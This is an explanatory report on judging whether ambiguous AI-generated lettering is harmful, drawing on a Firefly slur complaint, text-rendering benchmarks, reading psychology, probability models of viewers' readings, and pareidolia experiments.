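# Who Decides Whether an Ambiguous AI-Generated Image or Word Is Harmful

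## What makes a generated image or word ambiguous

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. The lettering in these pictures, such as on shop signs, labels and book covers, sometimes comes out smeared, incomplete or misspelled. People may then read different words in the same marks, or one person may read a word where another sees a smudge. If one of those words is offensive, somebody has to decide whether the image is harmful. The same problem arises without lettering, for instance when a red patch looks like blood to some viewers and paint to others.

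A complaint about Firefly, Adobe's image generator, shows how little evidence there may be for judging an image. On 27 May, jima58052571 (2026) wrote on Adobe's support forum, in *Why would Firefly add a derogeory word/ethic slur to my image*, that the program had put a racial slur into a picture. The user had asked for a collage without lettering, in light blues, whites and creams, to illustrate an article on real-estate business practices. The collage could include a computer, tax documents, receipts, "condo images", a car, and a diverse group of people looking at a house. An Adobe community manager apologised, promised to share the feedback, ran the prompt again and posted the new result.

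Nobody in the thread explained where the word came from. It may have been a garbled attempt at "condo", which contains every letter of the slur, but the thread offers no way to test that guess. In an earlier complaint, *why would it add things about race* (dennis_2510, 2025), Firefly had written unrequested words about skin tone into an image, and a forum member who tried it got similar wording. That member guessed that Firefly adds diversity terms to the prompt and then writes them in the image instead of depicting them. This would explain stray descriptions of people better than it would explain a slur.

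### How a generator draws letters

Many image generators form the letters on a sign in the same way as they form a brick or a leaf, without looking up the letter shapes in a font. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes the usual process. A neural network starts from random noise in a compressed version of the image and removes some of the noise at each step, guided by an encoded form of the prompt. A decoder then turns the result into pixels. A small error that would leave a leaf recognizable can turn an R into a P or into no letter at all.

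One weakness is the way prompts are encoded. Text encoders commonly split a prompt into words and fragments of words, so the image network may never receive the spelling. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (Liu, Garrette and colleagues, 2022) compared these encoders with ones that take in individual characters, and the character-aware models gained more than 30 percentage points of accuracy on rare words. Developers have since built the idea into their systems. The model in the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) processes text letter by letter, but only where the prompt puts it in quotation marks. This should help with a sign the user has asked for, but not with an unquoted phrase such as "condo images" if the model writes it into the image without being asked.

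Spelling can also fail while the image is forming. In *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on small artificial images that followed a known rule. In one set, each image held four handwritten digits, and the top two always had the same sum as the bottom two. The models soon drew good digits, but for a long stretch of training most of the combinations broke the rule. To see why, the researchers measured how much of the network's sensitivity, when it worked on one digit, came from that digit's own patch of the image. On a scale from 0 to 1, the figure for one common architecture stayed above 0.75 throughout training, and only 20.6% of that network's images ended up obeying the rule. A second architecture reached about 90%, largely by memorising. Fewer than 0.5% of the images from either network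 showed a valid combination that was absent from the training data. These are toy problems, far removed from a commercial generator, but they show how a model can draw every symbol well and still combine them into nonsense.

The model may also lose fine strokes when it compresses the image. *UltraText Bench* (2026), a test of generated lettering, lists this and the scarcity of well-described lettering in training data among the probable causes of bad text, but it did not test either one.

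Clean letters in the wrong order give a wrong word that nearly everyone will read the same way. Broken or merged strokes can create perceptual ambiguity, which means that different viewers, or the same viewer at different times, give the output different readings. A reading is whatever a particular viewer takes the output to say or show. The two failures can also occur together. *StepX-OPD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an older system that printed "sixx ttutttas" across a picture of eight turtles. Many people will read that as "six turtles", though neither word is there.

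### How often lettering still fails

Malformed letters have become uncommon in images from the best models of late 2026. *TextCanvasBench* (Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine generators on 1,600 prompts for items such as posters, slides and signs, with a median of 240 characters of required text per image. A program then transcribed each result and marked the deformed letters. With English prompts, GPT-Image-2 scored 97.74 out of 100 for letter quality and Nano Banana Pro scored 95.47. FLUX.1 [dev] and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, two open models from 2024 that anyone can still download and run, scored 70.97 and 50.06.

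GPT Image 2, the leading model, did even better in *UltraText Bench*, which covers 24 model configurations. It scored 99.35 out of 100, and 83.6% of its valid images received the maximum on all six of the ratings behind that score, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 7.48. A vision-language model (a model that takes images and text as input and answers in text) gave these ratings, so 99.35 does not mean that 99.35% of the letters were right. One image with visibly degraded small characters got full marks. The two benchmarks also give different scores for how faithfully GPT Image 2 reproduces the required text. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues report 70.83, while the nearest equivalent in *UltraText Bench* is 99.23. The benchmarks use different prompts and scoring methods. *TextCanvasBench* counts edits and penalises surplus text, while *UltraText Bench* uses an overall rating. The letter-quality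 score is probably the better guide to perceptual ambiguity because it concerns the shapes themselves.

Human judges have been harsher. For *TIQA*, Koltsov, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 1,500 text-heavy images from ten recent generators, including GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro but not GPT Image 2. They told raters to score only how the lettering looked and to ignore meaning and spelling as far as possible. The average score was 2.57 on a scale from 0 to 5, and *TIQA* describes "rare but severe failures" even among the newer models. For Chinese, *TextVerifier* (2026) reports 642 human-confirmed errors among 7,358 generated characters (8.7%), but those characters may not be a random sample of what generators produce.

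All of these figures concern text that somebody asked for, but the Firefly user had asked for none. The most useful evidence on unrequested text comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied images whose prompts neither requested nor forbade lettering and used text-recognition software to count words from the prompt that appeared in them. The table gives their counts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and for a version trained further to improve several abilities at once, including rendering text.

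| Kind of prompt | Images per model | Any text: original / further-trained | Prompt wording in the text: original / further-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text expected in the scene | 4,899 | 166 / 699 | 21 / 218 |
| Names an object that bears text | 384 | 149 / 273 | 54 / 178 |

The Firefly prompt, with its tax documents and receipts, belongs with the second row, where the further-trained model wrote wording from the prompt into 46% of its images. So a generator could quite plausibly try to write "condo" on something. But the models tested were older and did not include Firefly, and the count would have missed a garbled "condo" because the software looked for wording that matched the prompt. There is also evidence on the other side. When Wang and colleagues wrote 100 purely descriptive prompts with nothing in the scene to write on, none of the six models they tried copied a prompt word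 in any of 400 images.

Explicitly banning text in the prompt does not fully work either. *TangPoetryBench* (2026) asked models to illustrate classical Chinese poems and forbade any writing in the images, but 119 of 1,280 images (9.3%) still had leaked or garbled characters. None of these studies counts offensive words, which other researchers have measured separately. Even a low rate would not eliminate the problem, because a service that spoils one image in ten thousand still produces a hundred bad ones per million.

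### What people see, whether it is harmful, and who decides

The Firefly thread mixes three questions that are better treated separately: what viewers see in the marks, whether that reading is harmful, and who has the authority to settle either question. The user reported a word and called it racist, and Adobe's community manager apologised without discussing the lettering. There was little to discuss if the letters were crisp, but if they were smeared, a second viewer might have seen a botched "condo", and the apology would have been based on one person's reading.

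People can disagree about what an image shows, as well as about whether it is harmful. *TangPoetryBench* provides a small example from a study with no offensive content at stake. Its survey had a flag for images in which the poem's text had leaked into the picture. When the researchers inspected the images themselves, they concluded that the flag had missed 20 cases and wrongly marked 12. They treated their own inspection as the correct answer, which may well have been sensible, but it was still a decision about whose view of the images counted.

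At present, who decides depends on where in the process the question comes up. A software filter may act first, and then the user decides whether to complain. Adobe (2026) tells Firefly users who see the message "We can't process this prompt" to reword the prompt in line with its guidelines. This kind of filter checks the request, and nothing in the collage prompt would have triggered it. It can also block people who have a good reason for asking. Walden, in *overt racism*, complained in January 2026 that Firefly had blocked a prompt on racial justice, and asked Adobe for a clear explanation.

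Paid raters, who label outputs for an evaluation, judge large numbers of cases. Koltsov and colleagues used about 4,500 of them to score cropped pieces of lettering, and admitted only those who answered at least eight of ten test questions correctly, so the raters' answers already reflected the researchers' view of good lettering. A policy team writes the guidelines for the filter and the raters and decides what to test for. Adobe Design's *Reducing biased and harmful outcomes in generative AI*, an older account of Firefly's development, describes product teams that assessed the likely human impact and tested the program relentlessly to limit offensive content. A regulator or court outside the company may make the final decision, as some have for ambiguous words and pictures made by people.

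The people who make these decisions do not all answer the same question. The raters in *TIQA* judged how letters looked and were told to ignore the content of the text. A policy team can declare a word unacceptable without looking at the disputed image. An evaluator who asks people only whether an output is harmful cannot tell whether someone who answers "no" missed the word or saw it and did not mind.

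### The chance that a viewer finds an output harmful

A short formula keeps the two parts separate. For a given output and a given group of viewers,

P(harmful) = Σ P(reading) × P(judged harmful, given that reading),

where the sum runs over all the readings that viewers give. In words: take each reading, multiply the chance that a viewer has it by the chance that a viewer who has it judges the output harmful, and add up the results. This is the ordinary rule for total probability. It requires that every viewer falls under exactly one reading, so "no word at all" has to be on the list.

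Suppose someone asks an image generator for a street of shops, one with SHIRTS on its sign. The sign is clear except for the R, which the model has smeared into a grey blur. Most viewers would still read SHIRTS. Some would take the blur for dirt or a gap and read the swear word left without the R. A few would make out no word. All numbers about this sign in this report are invented.

| Reading | Chance of the reading | Chance that it is judged harmful | Product |
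|---|---|---|---|
| SHIRTS | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The swear word | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| No word | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.12 |

If 20% of viewers read the swear word on the sign and 60% of those object, a viewer picked at random has a 12% chance of finding it harmful. The total would be the same if 60% read the swear word and 20% of those objected, but the two signs would call for different remedies. Redrawing the R helps in both cases, but most people who read the swear word on the second sign don't mind it, so the argument is about whether the minority's objection should prevail. The setting can also change the result, even if the lettering stays the same. If the first sign were over a children's clothes shop and the share of swear-word readers who object rose from 60% to 90%, the total would rise to 18%.

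The 0.60 has to come from people who read the swear word on this sign. A general poll on whether the word is offensive could give a different figure, because people who quickly spot a swear word may be more or less relaxed about swearing than others. Some viewers will see both SHIRTS and the swear word at once. They need a separate row because they know the intended word but may still object.

The formula has no term for what the user asked for or how the letters came about. Whether the Firefly slur began as "condo" matters a lot to an engineer who wants to prevent the next one, and perhaps to anyone assigning blame, but it affects the total only if viewers know about it and judge the image differently as a result. The formula also doesn't measure how badly the word hurts the people who see it, and someone still has to decide whether 12% is too many.

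## Predicting how people will read a damaged word

The formula uses the chance of each reading, which an evaluator can measure only by showing the output to people. Research on how people read can still narrow down which readings to expect, which helps the evaluator choose which outputs to test and which answers to watch for. It also explains how two people can look at the same smear and each be sure of a different word. Readers combine the marks with what they know about words, and they don't all know or expect the same things.

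### Why a letter is easier to see inside a word

Psychologists have known since the 1880s that people who glimpse a string of letters identify them better if the string is a word. This could have been guesswork, since someone who sees W, O and R can guess a likely last letter. McClelland and Rumelhart (1981) describe in *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception* how the psychologist Gerald Reicher controlled for this in 1969. He flashed up a string such as WORD, covered it with a pattern, and asked people which of two letters, such as D or K, had been in a given position. Both letters make a word, so knowing that the string was a word didn't help people choose. They still chose correctly more often when the letter had been in a word than when it had been in a jumble, or even on its own. Another psychologist, Daniel Wheeler, soon confirmed this word superiority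 effect with tighter controls.

Massol and Grainger (2025), in *Word superiority and sentence superiority effects in post-cued letter-in-string identification*, showed 90 French speakers a short string of letters for half a second. A row of hash marks then replaced it, an underline marked one position, and the participants typed the letter that had been there. They were right 93.6% of the time in real words, 83.5% in pronounceable made-up words and 52.8% in strings of consonants. Because they could type any letter, informed guessing probably accounts for part of the gap. Jordan, Akkaya and colleagues (2024), in *The Reicher-Wheeler paradigm in word recognition research*, point out that Reicher's procedure suppresses such guessing and that a range of later publications misdescribe the procedure. Whether people see a letter or guess it matters for a theory of vision, but less for predicting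 complaints, because a person looking at a sign is free to guess.

Knowing words can also cause a reader to misread. *Letters, Words, Sentences, and Reading* (Grainger, 2024), a review, gives the example of the made-up word PABLE, which some people see as TABLE when they glimpse it. A garbled sign can cause the same mistake, and the familiar word a viewer sees may be offensive.

The shapes of the letters matter as well. Lally and Rastle (2022), in *Orthographic and feature-level contributions to letter identification*, showed 72 English speakers strings such as "snow" for 33 to 83 milliseconds, depending on the reader. The participants then chose between the N and another letter, which either looked similar, like the H of "show", or didn't, like the T of "stow". The odds of a correct answer were 22% lower when the other letter looked similar, and 3.7 times as high when the string was a real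 word rather than a string of consonants. Familiarity with the word had a much larger effect than letter similarity, but it gave no extra protection against look-alikes. That makes sense, because knowing English is not enough to choose between two real words, such as "snow" and "show", that differ by one doubtful letter.

These experiments showed clean type very briefly, so the results may differ for a smeared sign that people can look at for as long as they like. McClelland and Rumelhart report that the advantage of words over jumbles becomes quite small when the letters are faint or indistinct and no pattern follows them. However, Lally and Rastle cite experiments in which distorting the letters did less damage in real words than in made-up ones. It seems safe to expect people to favour familiar words when they read a damaged sign, but the laboratory percentages can't be assumed to apply.

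### How a reader settles on one word

McClelland and Rumelhart explained the pull with a computer model, called interactive activation, which has inspired many later models of reading. It has three levels: strokes, letters and words. Each letter and each word has an activation, a number between −0.2 and 1 that stands for how strongly the program currently favours it. Common words start slightly higher than rare ones. The program then repeats the following steps, with all the levels working at once:

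1. Each stroke it has detected raises the letters that contain that stroke and lowers the rest. The lowering is 30 times as strong, so one contrary stroke is enough to rule a letter out.
2. Each active letter raises the words that have it in that position and lowers the others.
3. Active words lower one another, because the marks can spell only one word at a time.
4. Active words raise their own letters, which then support those words more strongly.

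In each cycle, an activation a changes according to the rule

new a = a − 0.07 × (a − r) + N,

where r is the starting level and N is the combined push from everything connected to it. The middle term makes the activation drift back towards its starting level once the support stops. The program also shrinks N as the activation nears its upper or lower limit.

The researchers tested the program on the word WORK with a damaged last letter, whose remaining strokes fitted both K and R. At first, the activations of K and R rose together. But WORK was the only one of the 1,179 four-letter words in the program's vocabulary that fitted all the marks, and by about the fourth cycle its support was raising K above R. WORD rose briefly because its first three letters matched, until competition from WORK pushed it back down. WORK's activation ended at about 0.8. R stayed moderately active because the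 strokes still supported it, though it had no support from any word.

The model turns activations into answers by giving each letter a strength of e raised to ten times its recent average activation, then dividing by the total for all the letters. If K averaged 0.8 and R averaged 0.5 (a value chosen here for illustration), their strengths would be e⁸ and e⁵, a ratio of about 20 to 1, so a moderate lead in activation becomes near-certainty in the answer. This may be why people who have settled on a word often seem surprised that anyone could read it differently.

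The outcome is less predictable when two words fit about equally well. The more common word starts with an advantage, but the two can also suppress each other so much that neither is selected, which would correspond to a viewer seeing no word.

The 1981 model can't handle the SHIRTS sign. Its vocabulary contains only four-letter words and no plurals. A longer word list would fix that, but the model also ties every letter to a numbered position. The T is fifth in SHIRTS and fourth in the swear word, so a viewer who skips over the blur has to move the T and the final S one place to the left. The model has no way to make that shift, though experiments with misplaced letters show that people can.

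### Letters in the wrong place

JUGDE looks more like JUDGE than JUPTE does, although both misspellings have just three letters in the right position. This is the transposed-letter effect. Perea, Baciero and colleagues (2021), in *Do Grading Gray Stimuli Help to Encode Letter Position?*, describe two kinds of explanation. In one, the eye places letters imprecisely, so the G and the D each count a little towards the neighbouring position. In the other, readers register pairs of letters in order, such as J before D and U before E, and JUGDE keeps nine of the ten pairs in JUDGE. The second account would explain the trouble with the SHIRTS sign. Every ordered pair in the swear word is also in SHIRTS, so losing the R removes evidence for SHIRTS but none for the swear word.

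Perea and colleagues tested whether a clear visual cue to letter order would make transposed letters less confusing. They asked 36 students to decide as quickly as possible whether strings were English words. The 120 misspelled items had two letters either transposed (JUGDE) or replaced (JUPTE), and each student saw only one version of each item. In half the trials, the letters grew steadily darker from left to right. The students were slower and made more errors with the transposed letters than with the replaced ones, and the shading did not reduce this difference, though it slowed responses to real words by 18 milliseconds. Imprecise vision is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the effect almost disappears in braille, which suggests that vision contributes.

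*Single Word Reading in the Real World* (Mirault and Grainger, 2021) tested whether the same thing happens on a road sign. On a simulated motorway, 68 French speakers moved at about 100 kilometres an hour towards a blue sign with white lettering and had to say whether it showed a real word. Some of the false words were based on words that suit a road, and others on words that don't, such as "garden". The table shows how often people accepted a false word as real.

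| Source of the false word | Two letters swapped | Two letters replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Word that suits driving | 15.64% | 1.54% |
| Unrelated word | 11.34% | 1.10% |

People missed swapped letters about ten times as often as replaced ones. They still caught the swap more than four times out of five, but they had been looking for false words. Somebody glancing at a generated street scene has no reason to do that and would probably miss more.

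An evaluator also needs to know how much the effect varies between readers. Lee, Pagán and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading*, tracked the eyes of 100 adults as they read sentences. While a reader was still looking at the word before "monkey", the screen showed "monkey", "mnokey" or "mrekey" as the next word, then switched to the correct spelling as the reader's eyes moved to it. Readers then looked at "monkey" for an average of 250 milliseconds after the correct preview, 257 after the one with swapped letters and 290 after the one with replaced letters. Readers with higher vocabulary and spelling scores read faster overall, but their scores did not reliably predict the size of the transposed-letter effect.

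That is reassuring for a panel of skilled readers. But the participants were students and staff at one English university, all native speakers without known reading difficulties, with an average age just under 20. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which the effect differed between stronger and weaker readers among children, and between adults with and without dyslexia. Their result is therefore not a sound basis for predicting how those groups, or people reading a second language, will read a damaged word.

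### How much the surroundings help

Other words nearby can make a letter easier to identify. When Massol and Grainger showed four French words at once, people named a letter correctly 91.8% of the time if the words formed a grammatical sentence and 85.3% if the same words were out of order. They explain this by extending the 1981 model so that a sentence supports its words as a word supports its letters. Neighbouring words can also make a letter harder to identify. In a later experiment, people correctly named letters in real words 83.5% of the time when the words were in a sentence, compared with 93.6% for another group who saw each word alone.

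Most of the help readers get from a sentence seems to come from its grammar. Grainger's review attributes about 20% of the help to meaning, based on comparing ordinary sentences with grammatical but odd ones such as "that dog has wings". A single word on a shop sign has no surrounding grammar, so only meaning, the weaker influence, is left to help the reader.

The motorway experiment directly tested whether a scene can do the same. If it can, people should have accepted more false words when the original word suited a road. They accepted 15.64% of those, compared with 11.34% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Mirault and Grainger suspect that few of their words were closely enough tied to driving, and suggest trying place names. Clothes in a shop window may well hint more strongly at SHIRTS than a motorway does at most words. Still, how much a scene affects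 the reading of a damaged sign needs to be measured, and the calculation that follows has to assume it.

### Bayes' rule and the SHIRTS sign

Bayes' rule shows how expectations and marks ought to combine. McClelland (2013), in *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks*, sets it out for letters and words. For a word w,

P(w | marks) = P(w) × P(marks | w) ÷ Σ P(v) × P(marks | v),

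where the sum runs over every candidate word v, including w itself. P(w), the prior, is how strongly the reader expects the word before looking at the marks. P(marks | w), the likelihood, is the chance of getting marks like these if w was the intended word. The likelihoods of different words don't have to add up to 1.

Suppose the marks on the sign have a likelihood of 0.2 if the word is SHIRTS and 0.6 if it is the swear word. SHIRTS would require a badly malformed R, while the swear word would require only a stray blur.

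| Setting | Priors: SHIRTS / swear word | Prior × likelihood | Probability of SHIRTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes shop | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.19 / 0.03 | 0.19 ÷ 0.22 = 86% |
| No context | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.12 / 0.24 | 0.12 ÷ 0.36 = 33% |

The marks are the same in both rows and favour the swear word by three to one. SHIRTS is the more probable reading only if the reader's prior probability for it was above 0.75, or odds of more than three to one.

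The rule's 86% for SHIRTS in the clothes-shop setting is one reader's degree of belief, not the share of viewers who will read SHIRTS. McClelland describes two ways of turning that belief into an answer. If all readers start from the same priors and each picks the likelier word, everyone reads SHIRTS over the clothes shop and nobody does without the context. If they pick each word in proportion to its probability, 86% read SHIRTS with the context and 33% without it. People often behave more like the second case, though not always. Viewers also differ in what they notice. If half of them notice the clothes shop and half don't, 50% read SHIRTS in the first case and about 60% in the second.

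The rule can also produce the split for this sign in the earlier table. If viewers answer in proportion to their beliefs, 70% for SHIRTS and 20% for the swear word corresponds to a prior of about 0.91 for SHIRTS, slightly below the clothes-shop figure. McClelland's version of the formula allows an extra term for marks with another cause, such as dirt, to account for the people who see no word.

Cropping can therefore change the result a great deal. If viewers answer in proportion to their beliefs and 60% of those who read the swear word object, the chance that a viewer finds the sign harmful is about 8% with the clothes shop in view and 40% without it. An evaluator who shows raters only the lettering, as the *TIQA* researchers did for a different purpose, may greatly overstate how often people who see the whole picture would find it harmful. A complaint that includes a close-up of the sign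 may be sincere even if few other people would read the word that way.

McClelland warns that the rule's results are valid only if its inputs are accurate, and that readers may rely on estimates that don't suit the situation. Someone who has just read about slurs in generated images will probably expect a slur more than other people do. Knowing that a machine made the picture could instead make SHIRTS seem more likely, because a viewer who expects mangled letters should find a ruined R less surprising. If that doubled the likelihood for SHIRTS to 0.4, its probability without context would rise from 33% to 50%.

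Bayes' rule and the 1981 model are closely related. In the model, the higher starting level of common words acts as a prior, and the support from the strokes acts as a likelihood. McClelland concedes that the original program combined them incorrectly and failed to fit some experimental results that simpler probability models did fit. A later version follows Bayes' rule. The rule is therefore a reasonable summary of how expectations and marks combine, as long as readers don't treat the invented numbers as measurements.

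### Measuring legibility

Likelihoods are hard to guess by eye, so data on which kinds of damage people can read through would help. Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, collected such data in a dataset called LEGIT. They replaced some of the letters in 7,600 common English words with similar-looking characters from the world's scripts. Paid raters then saw two damaged versions of the same word side by side, without the original, and said whether the first was more legible, the second was, both were equally legible, or neither was legible. The researchers made the comparisons harder over three rounds to find the border between readable and unreadable.

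Three raters judged each pair in the test set. All three gave the same answer for 49.1% of the pairs, two agreed for 43.6%, and all three differed for 7.3%. If they had picked among the four answers at random, all three would have agreed about 6% of the time. So people largely agree on legibility, although the researchers had removed raters who did badly on pairs with known answers.

The amount of damage to a word was a poor guide to whether people could read it. Seth and colleagues tried to predict legibility from the share of letters replaced and how closely each replacement resembled the original letter. This method was right in 68.0% of cases, compared with 51.2% for calling every word legible. A model trained on pictures of the damaged and original words reached 86.8%. Legibility evidently depends on which letters have changed and what they have turned into. Counting wrong letters, as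 some benchmarks do to score generated text, therefore reveals little about whether people can read the result.

LEGIT has several limits for judging generated images. The raters never had to write down the word, so they could misread it and still confidently call it legible. The researchers left out words of fewer than four letters because of this risk, since a damaged "man" may look like "ban". They also filtered out swear words and slurs to spare the raters. The replacement characters were whole and clean, while an image generator may smear a letter or merge it with the next one.

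Every word also appeared without context. Seth and colleagues reason that context can only help, so their data give a lower bound on legibility elsewhere. This is sensible if the context points to that word, but it may point to a different one. The swear word on the sign had a 67% probability without context and only 14% over the clothes shop.

### Listing the likely readings before testing anyone

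All this suggests a way to draw up a list of readings before any viewer sees the output:

1. Describe the damage before naming a word. For each position, write down every letter that the strokes could be, and consider "no letter" and "part of the next letter" as well. Lally and Rastle cite an experiment in which a glimpse of "docurnent" helped people recognise "document" more than "docusnent" did, because r and n together look like m.
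2. Look up every combination in a word list that includes names, slang, swear words and slurs, in each language that the viewers are likely to read. The blur on the sign could be an R, an F or nothing, which gives SHIRTS, SHIFTS and the swear word. SHIFTS was missing from the earlier table, and it isn't absurd over a clothes shop, since a shift is also a kind of dress.
3. Add words that the marks would spell if two neighbouring letters changed places, or if one letter were missing or repeated. Grainger reports that people find it harder to reject "silecnce", which repeats a letter of "silence", than "silernce", which adds a new one.
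4. Add the word that the prompt asked for, if there was one, and "no word".
5. Rank the readings by how common they are and how well they suit the surroundings, once for the whole image and once for a close-up. Keep any offensive reading on the list even if it ranks low, because the ranking depends on guesses about what viewers expect.

A second person, preferably of a different age or background, should make a separate list before the two compare lists, because each will know words that the other doesn't.

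The procedure works worst for short words. McClelland and Rumelhart note that only three letters can go in front of HIP to make a word, but 12 to 14 can go in front of INK. When one letter of a three-letter word is doubtful, many words can fit and the marks can be of little help in ranking them, so the order depends almost entirely on guesses about context.

Other scripts need their own version of the procedure. Marzouki, Al-Otaibi and colleagues (2022), in *Can the word superiority effect be modulated by serial position and prosodic structure?*, tested 32 students who spoke Arabic and English and found the word superiority effect in both languages. In Arabic, though, made-up words helped almost as much as real ones. The researchers attribute this to the way Arabic builds words by fitting a root of consonants into a limited set of patterns. Written Arabic also joins most of its letters and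 usually omits short vowels. Checking separate letters and then whole words therefore works less well for Arabic, and someone who reads the script should redesign the first two steps. The procedure is no use for a red patch that might be blood, because there is no dictionary of shapes to search.

Slang is harder to handle because word lists leave out any word their compilers don't know. Word counts from general text will also understate how common a slur is for the people it targets, who may recognise it from very few strokes. An evaluator who doesn't know the word has to learn it from a viewer who does.

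## Testing what viewers see without suggesting the answer

A list of possible readings is a set of guesses until viewers have seen the image, and a careless question can suggest one of those guesses to them. More viewers will probably report a slur if an evaluator asks "Can you see the slur on this sign?" than if the evaluator asks "What is in this picture?" Some of the additional reports will come from people who would have said yes about a sign with no lettering. Pareidolia is the psychological term for seeing a meaningful pattern, such as a face or a letter, where nobody put one. Psychologists have deliberately induced it in experiments for decades, and those experiments show what a fair test has to avoid.

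### Letters and faces in pure noise

Gosselin and Schyns (2003), in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, asked a few volunteers to look for the letter S in white noise, the random speckle of an untuned television. No image contained an S, but the volunteers firmly believed they had seen one. In a second experiment, people saw a smile in noise that filled the outline of a face. The researchers then worked out, for each point in the image, whether a dark or a light spot there made people more likely to report seeing the letter or smile. Together, these results form a picture of what the volunteers had in mind. This technique is called reverse correlation.

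Rieth, Lee and colleagues ran a much larger version in *Faces in the mist* (2011), with 211 students looking for letters and 488 looking for faces. The letter group practised on images made of dark blobs, and half of the images also contained a blurred letter such as "s" or "m". The letters became fainter and then, without the students' knowledge, disappeared. In the main test the students judged 480 images of pure noise, each for at most 0.6 seconds, and reported a letter in 36% of them. The vast majority of participants said afterwards that they were convinced some of the images had contained a target.

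However, the researchers had told the students to report a target about half the time, and had repeated the advice just before the noise-only images. While real letters were still appearing, the students reported letters in only 7% to 10% of the noise images. In the first block without any letters, the rate jumped to 32%. (These block-by-block figures leave out 11% of the group, who had missed too many clear letters or had reported hardly any in the noise.)

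A 2014 experiment by Jiangang Liu and colleagues, *Seeing Jesus in Toast*, followed much the same plan. According to Live Science's *Why It's Perfectly Normal to See Jesus in Toast*, the researchers told participants that half of the last set of images contained a face or a letter, when all of them were noise. The participants reported letters in 38% of the images and faces in 34%. In *No common factor for illusory percepts* (2023), Lhotka, Ischebeck and colleagues showed Liu's images to 82 adults but told them only that the targets would be very hard to see. The rate of false reports fell to about 10%, and 30% of the participants reported nothing in the hardest block. The researchers also cut the viewing time to 0.15 seconds, so the change in instructions may not explain the whole drop.

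The cleanest test of the wording gave a weaker result. In *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness*, Salge, Pollmann and Reeder (2020) told 42 people that about half the images would contain a face. They told another 37 to answer yes only if they had the impression of a face, and not to worry if they saw none for a while. The second group reported fewer faces, but the data were only about 1.7 times as likely if the wording mattered as if it didn't. Groups this small could fail to reveal even a fairly large effect.

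In *You Don't See What I See*, Partos, Cropper and Rawlings (2016) varied how many faces they told viewers to expect. They showed 95 students images of visual noise, half of which contained a faint face, and told some students to expect faces in 25% of the images, some 50% and some 75%. The 75% group reported more faces than the 50% group, both in images that contained a face and in images that didn't. The 25% group did not differ reliably from the 50% group on either rate. In an earlier experiment, Partos and colleagues asked 102 other students to say aloud what they saw, if anything, and got far fewer false reports.

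| Experiment | What viewers expected | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| Jiangang Liu's team, letters | A letter in half the images | 38% |
| Rieth and colleagues, letters | To report a letter about half the time | 36% |
| Partos and colleagues, faces | A face in 25%, 50% or 75% of the images | 23% on average |
| Lhotka and colleagues, letters and faces | Targets that would be very hard to see | 10% |
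| Partos and colleagues, spoken descriptions | Something meaningful in some of the images | 9%, counting only detailed descriptions |

The experiments differ in too many ways for the table to isolate the effect of instructions, but the two highest rates come from viewers who had heard that half the images would, or should, get a yes. People can see letters in a third of random patterns when told that the letters are there, but these results don't show that they do so naturally. The percentages also can't replace a test of a smeared sign, because a smear, unlike the blobs, contains real strokes.

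### Suggesting which word to see

A moderator who says "Check this for slurs" suggests both that there may be a word to find and what kind of word it is. *Seeing Inscriptions on the Shroud of Turin* (Jordan, Sheen and colleagues, 2015) tested that sort of suggestion. Some researchers claim to have found faint writing on the Shroud, which many Christians believe is the burial cloth of Jesus. Jordan and colleagues scanned a blank piece of modern linen and gave every participant the same print. They told half of them that it showed an artefact important to the Christian faith and the other half that it showed a simple piece of linen. Both groups read that the image might contain faint English words, wrote down any they could see, and then traced them on the print.

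| What viewers heard about the cloth | Viewers | Religious words | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important to Christianity, first experiment | 16 | 27 | 8 |
| Simple piece of linen, first experiment | 16 | 0 | 6 |
| Important to Christianity, second experiment | 40 | 92 | 26 |
| Simple piece of linen, second experiment | 40 | 0 | 23 |

The religious words included "God", "Jesus" and "church". The story about the cloth had almost no effect on how many other words people reported, so it didn't simply make them more willing to report words of any kind. Without the story, most people may have seen nothing, since the 16 viewers of plain linen in the first experiment reported six words in total.

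Jordan and colleagues argue that the participants really saw these words, because they could trace every one. That is some evidence, but a person asked to trace "God" after writing it down can probably find a G somewhere in a weave. An older experiment they describe suggests that hints affect people's answers as well as what they see. Its participants identified badly blurred words only 2% of the time, but did much better when they knew the words were related to baseball or American football. The hint helped even when it came after the word had disappeared, too late to change what reached the eye.

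Suggestion also affects what people hear. In 1985 the psychologists John Vokey and Don Read published *Subliminal Messages: Between the Devil and the Media* in response to fears that rock records contained backward satanic messages. Their listeners rarely picked out particular phrases in reversed speech unprompted, but readily heard them once they knew what to listen for. Discover magazine mentions the related White Christmas experiment, in which people report hearing music in pure white noise if someone has told them to expect it.

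A complaint that names the word suggests the answer to everyone who reads it. Visitors to the Firefly thread read a title reporting an ethnic slur before they saw the picture. Showing reviewers the prompt can bias them in the company's favour, because a reviewer who knows that the user asked for SHIRTS will probably read SHIRTS.

### Who is more prone to it

People differ a great deal in how much they see. Salge and colleagues cite an experiment in which 16 people looked for faces in noise and reported them at rates from about 8% to more than 50%. In *Image type reveals evolutionarily shaped perceptual and conceptual mechanisms of pareidolia*, Göbel, Camenzind and colleagues (2026) gave 81 adults five minutes with each picture and asked them to let their imagination run free and draw everything they could see. They drew a median of nine figures per picture, with a range from 2 to 42, and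 about as many for noise as for photographs.

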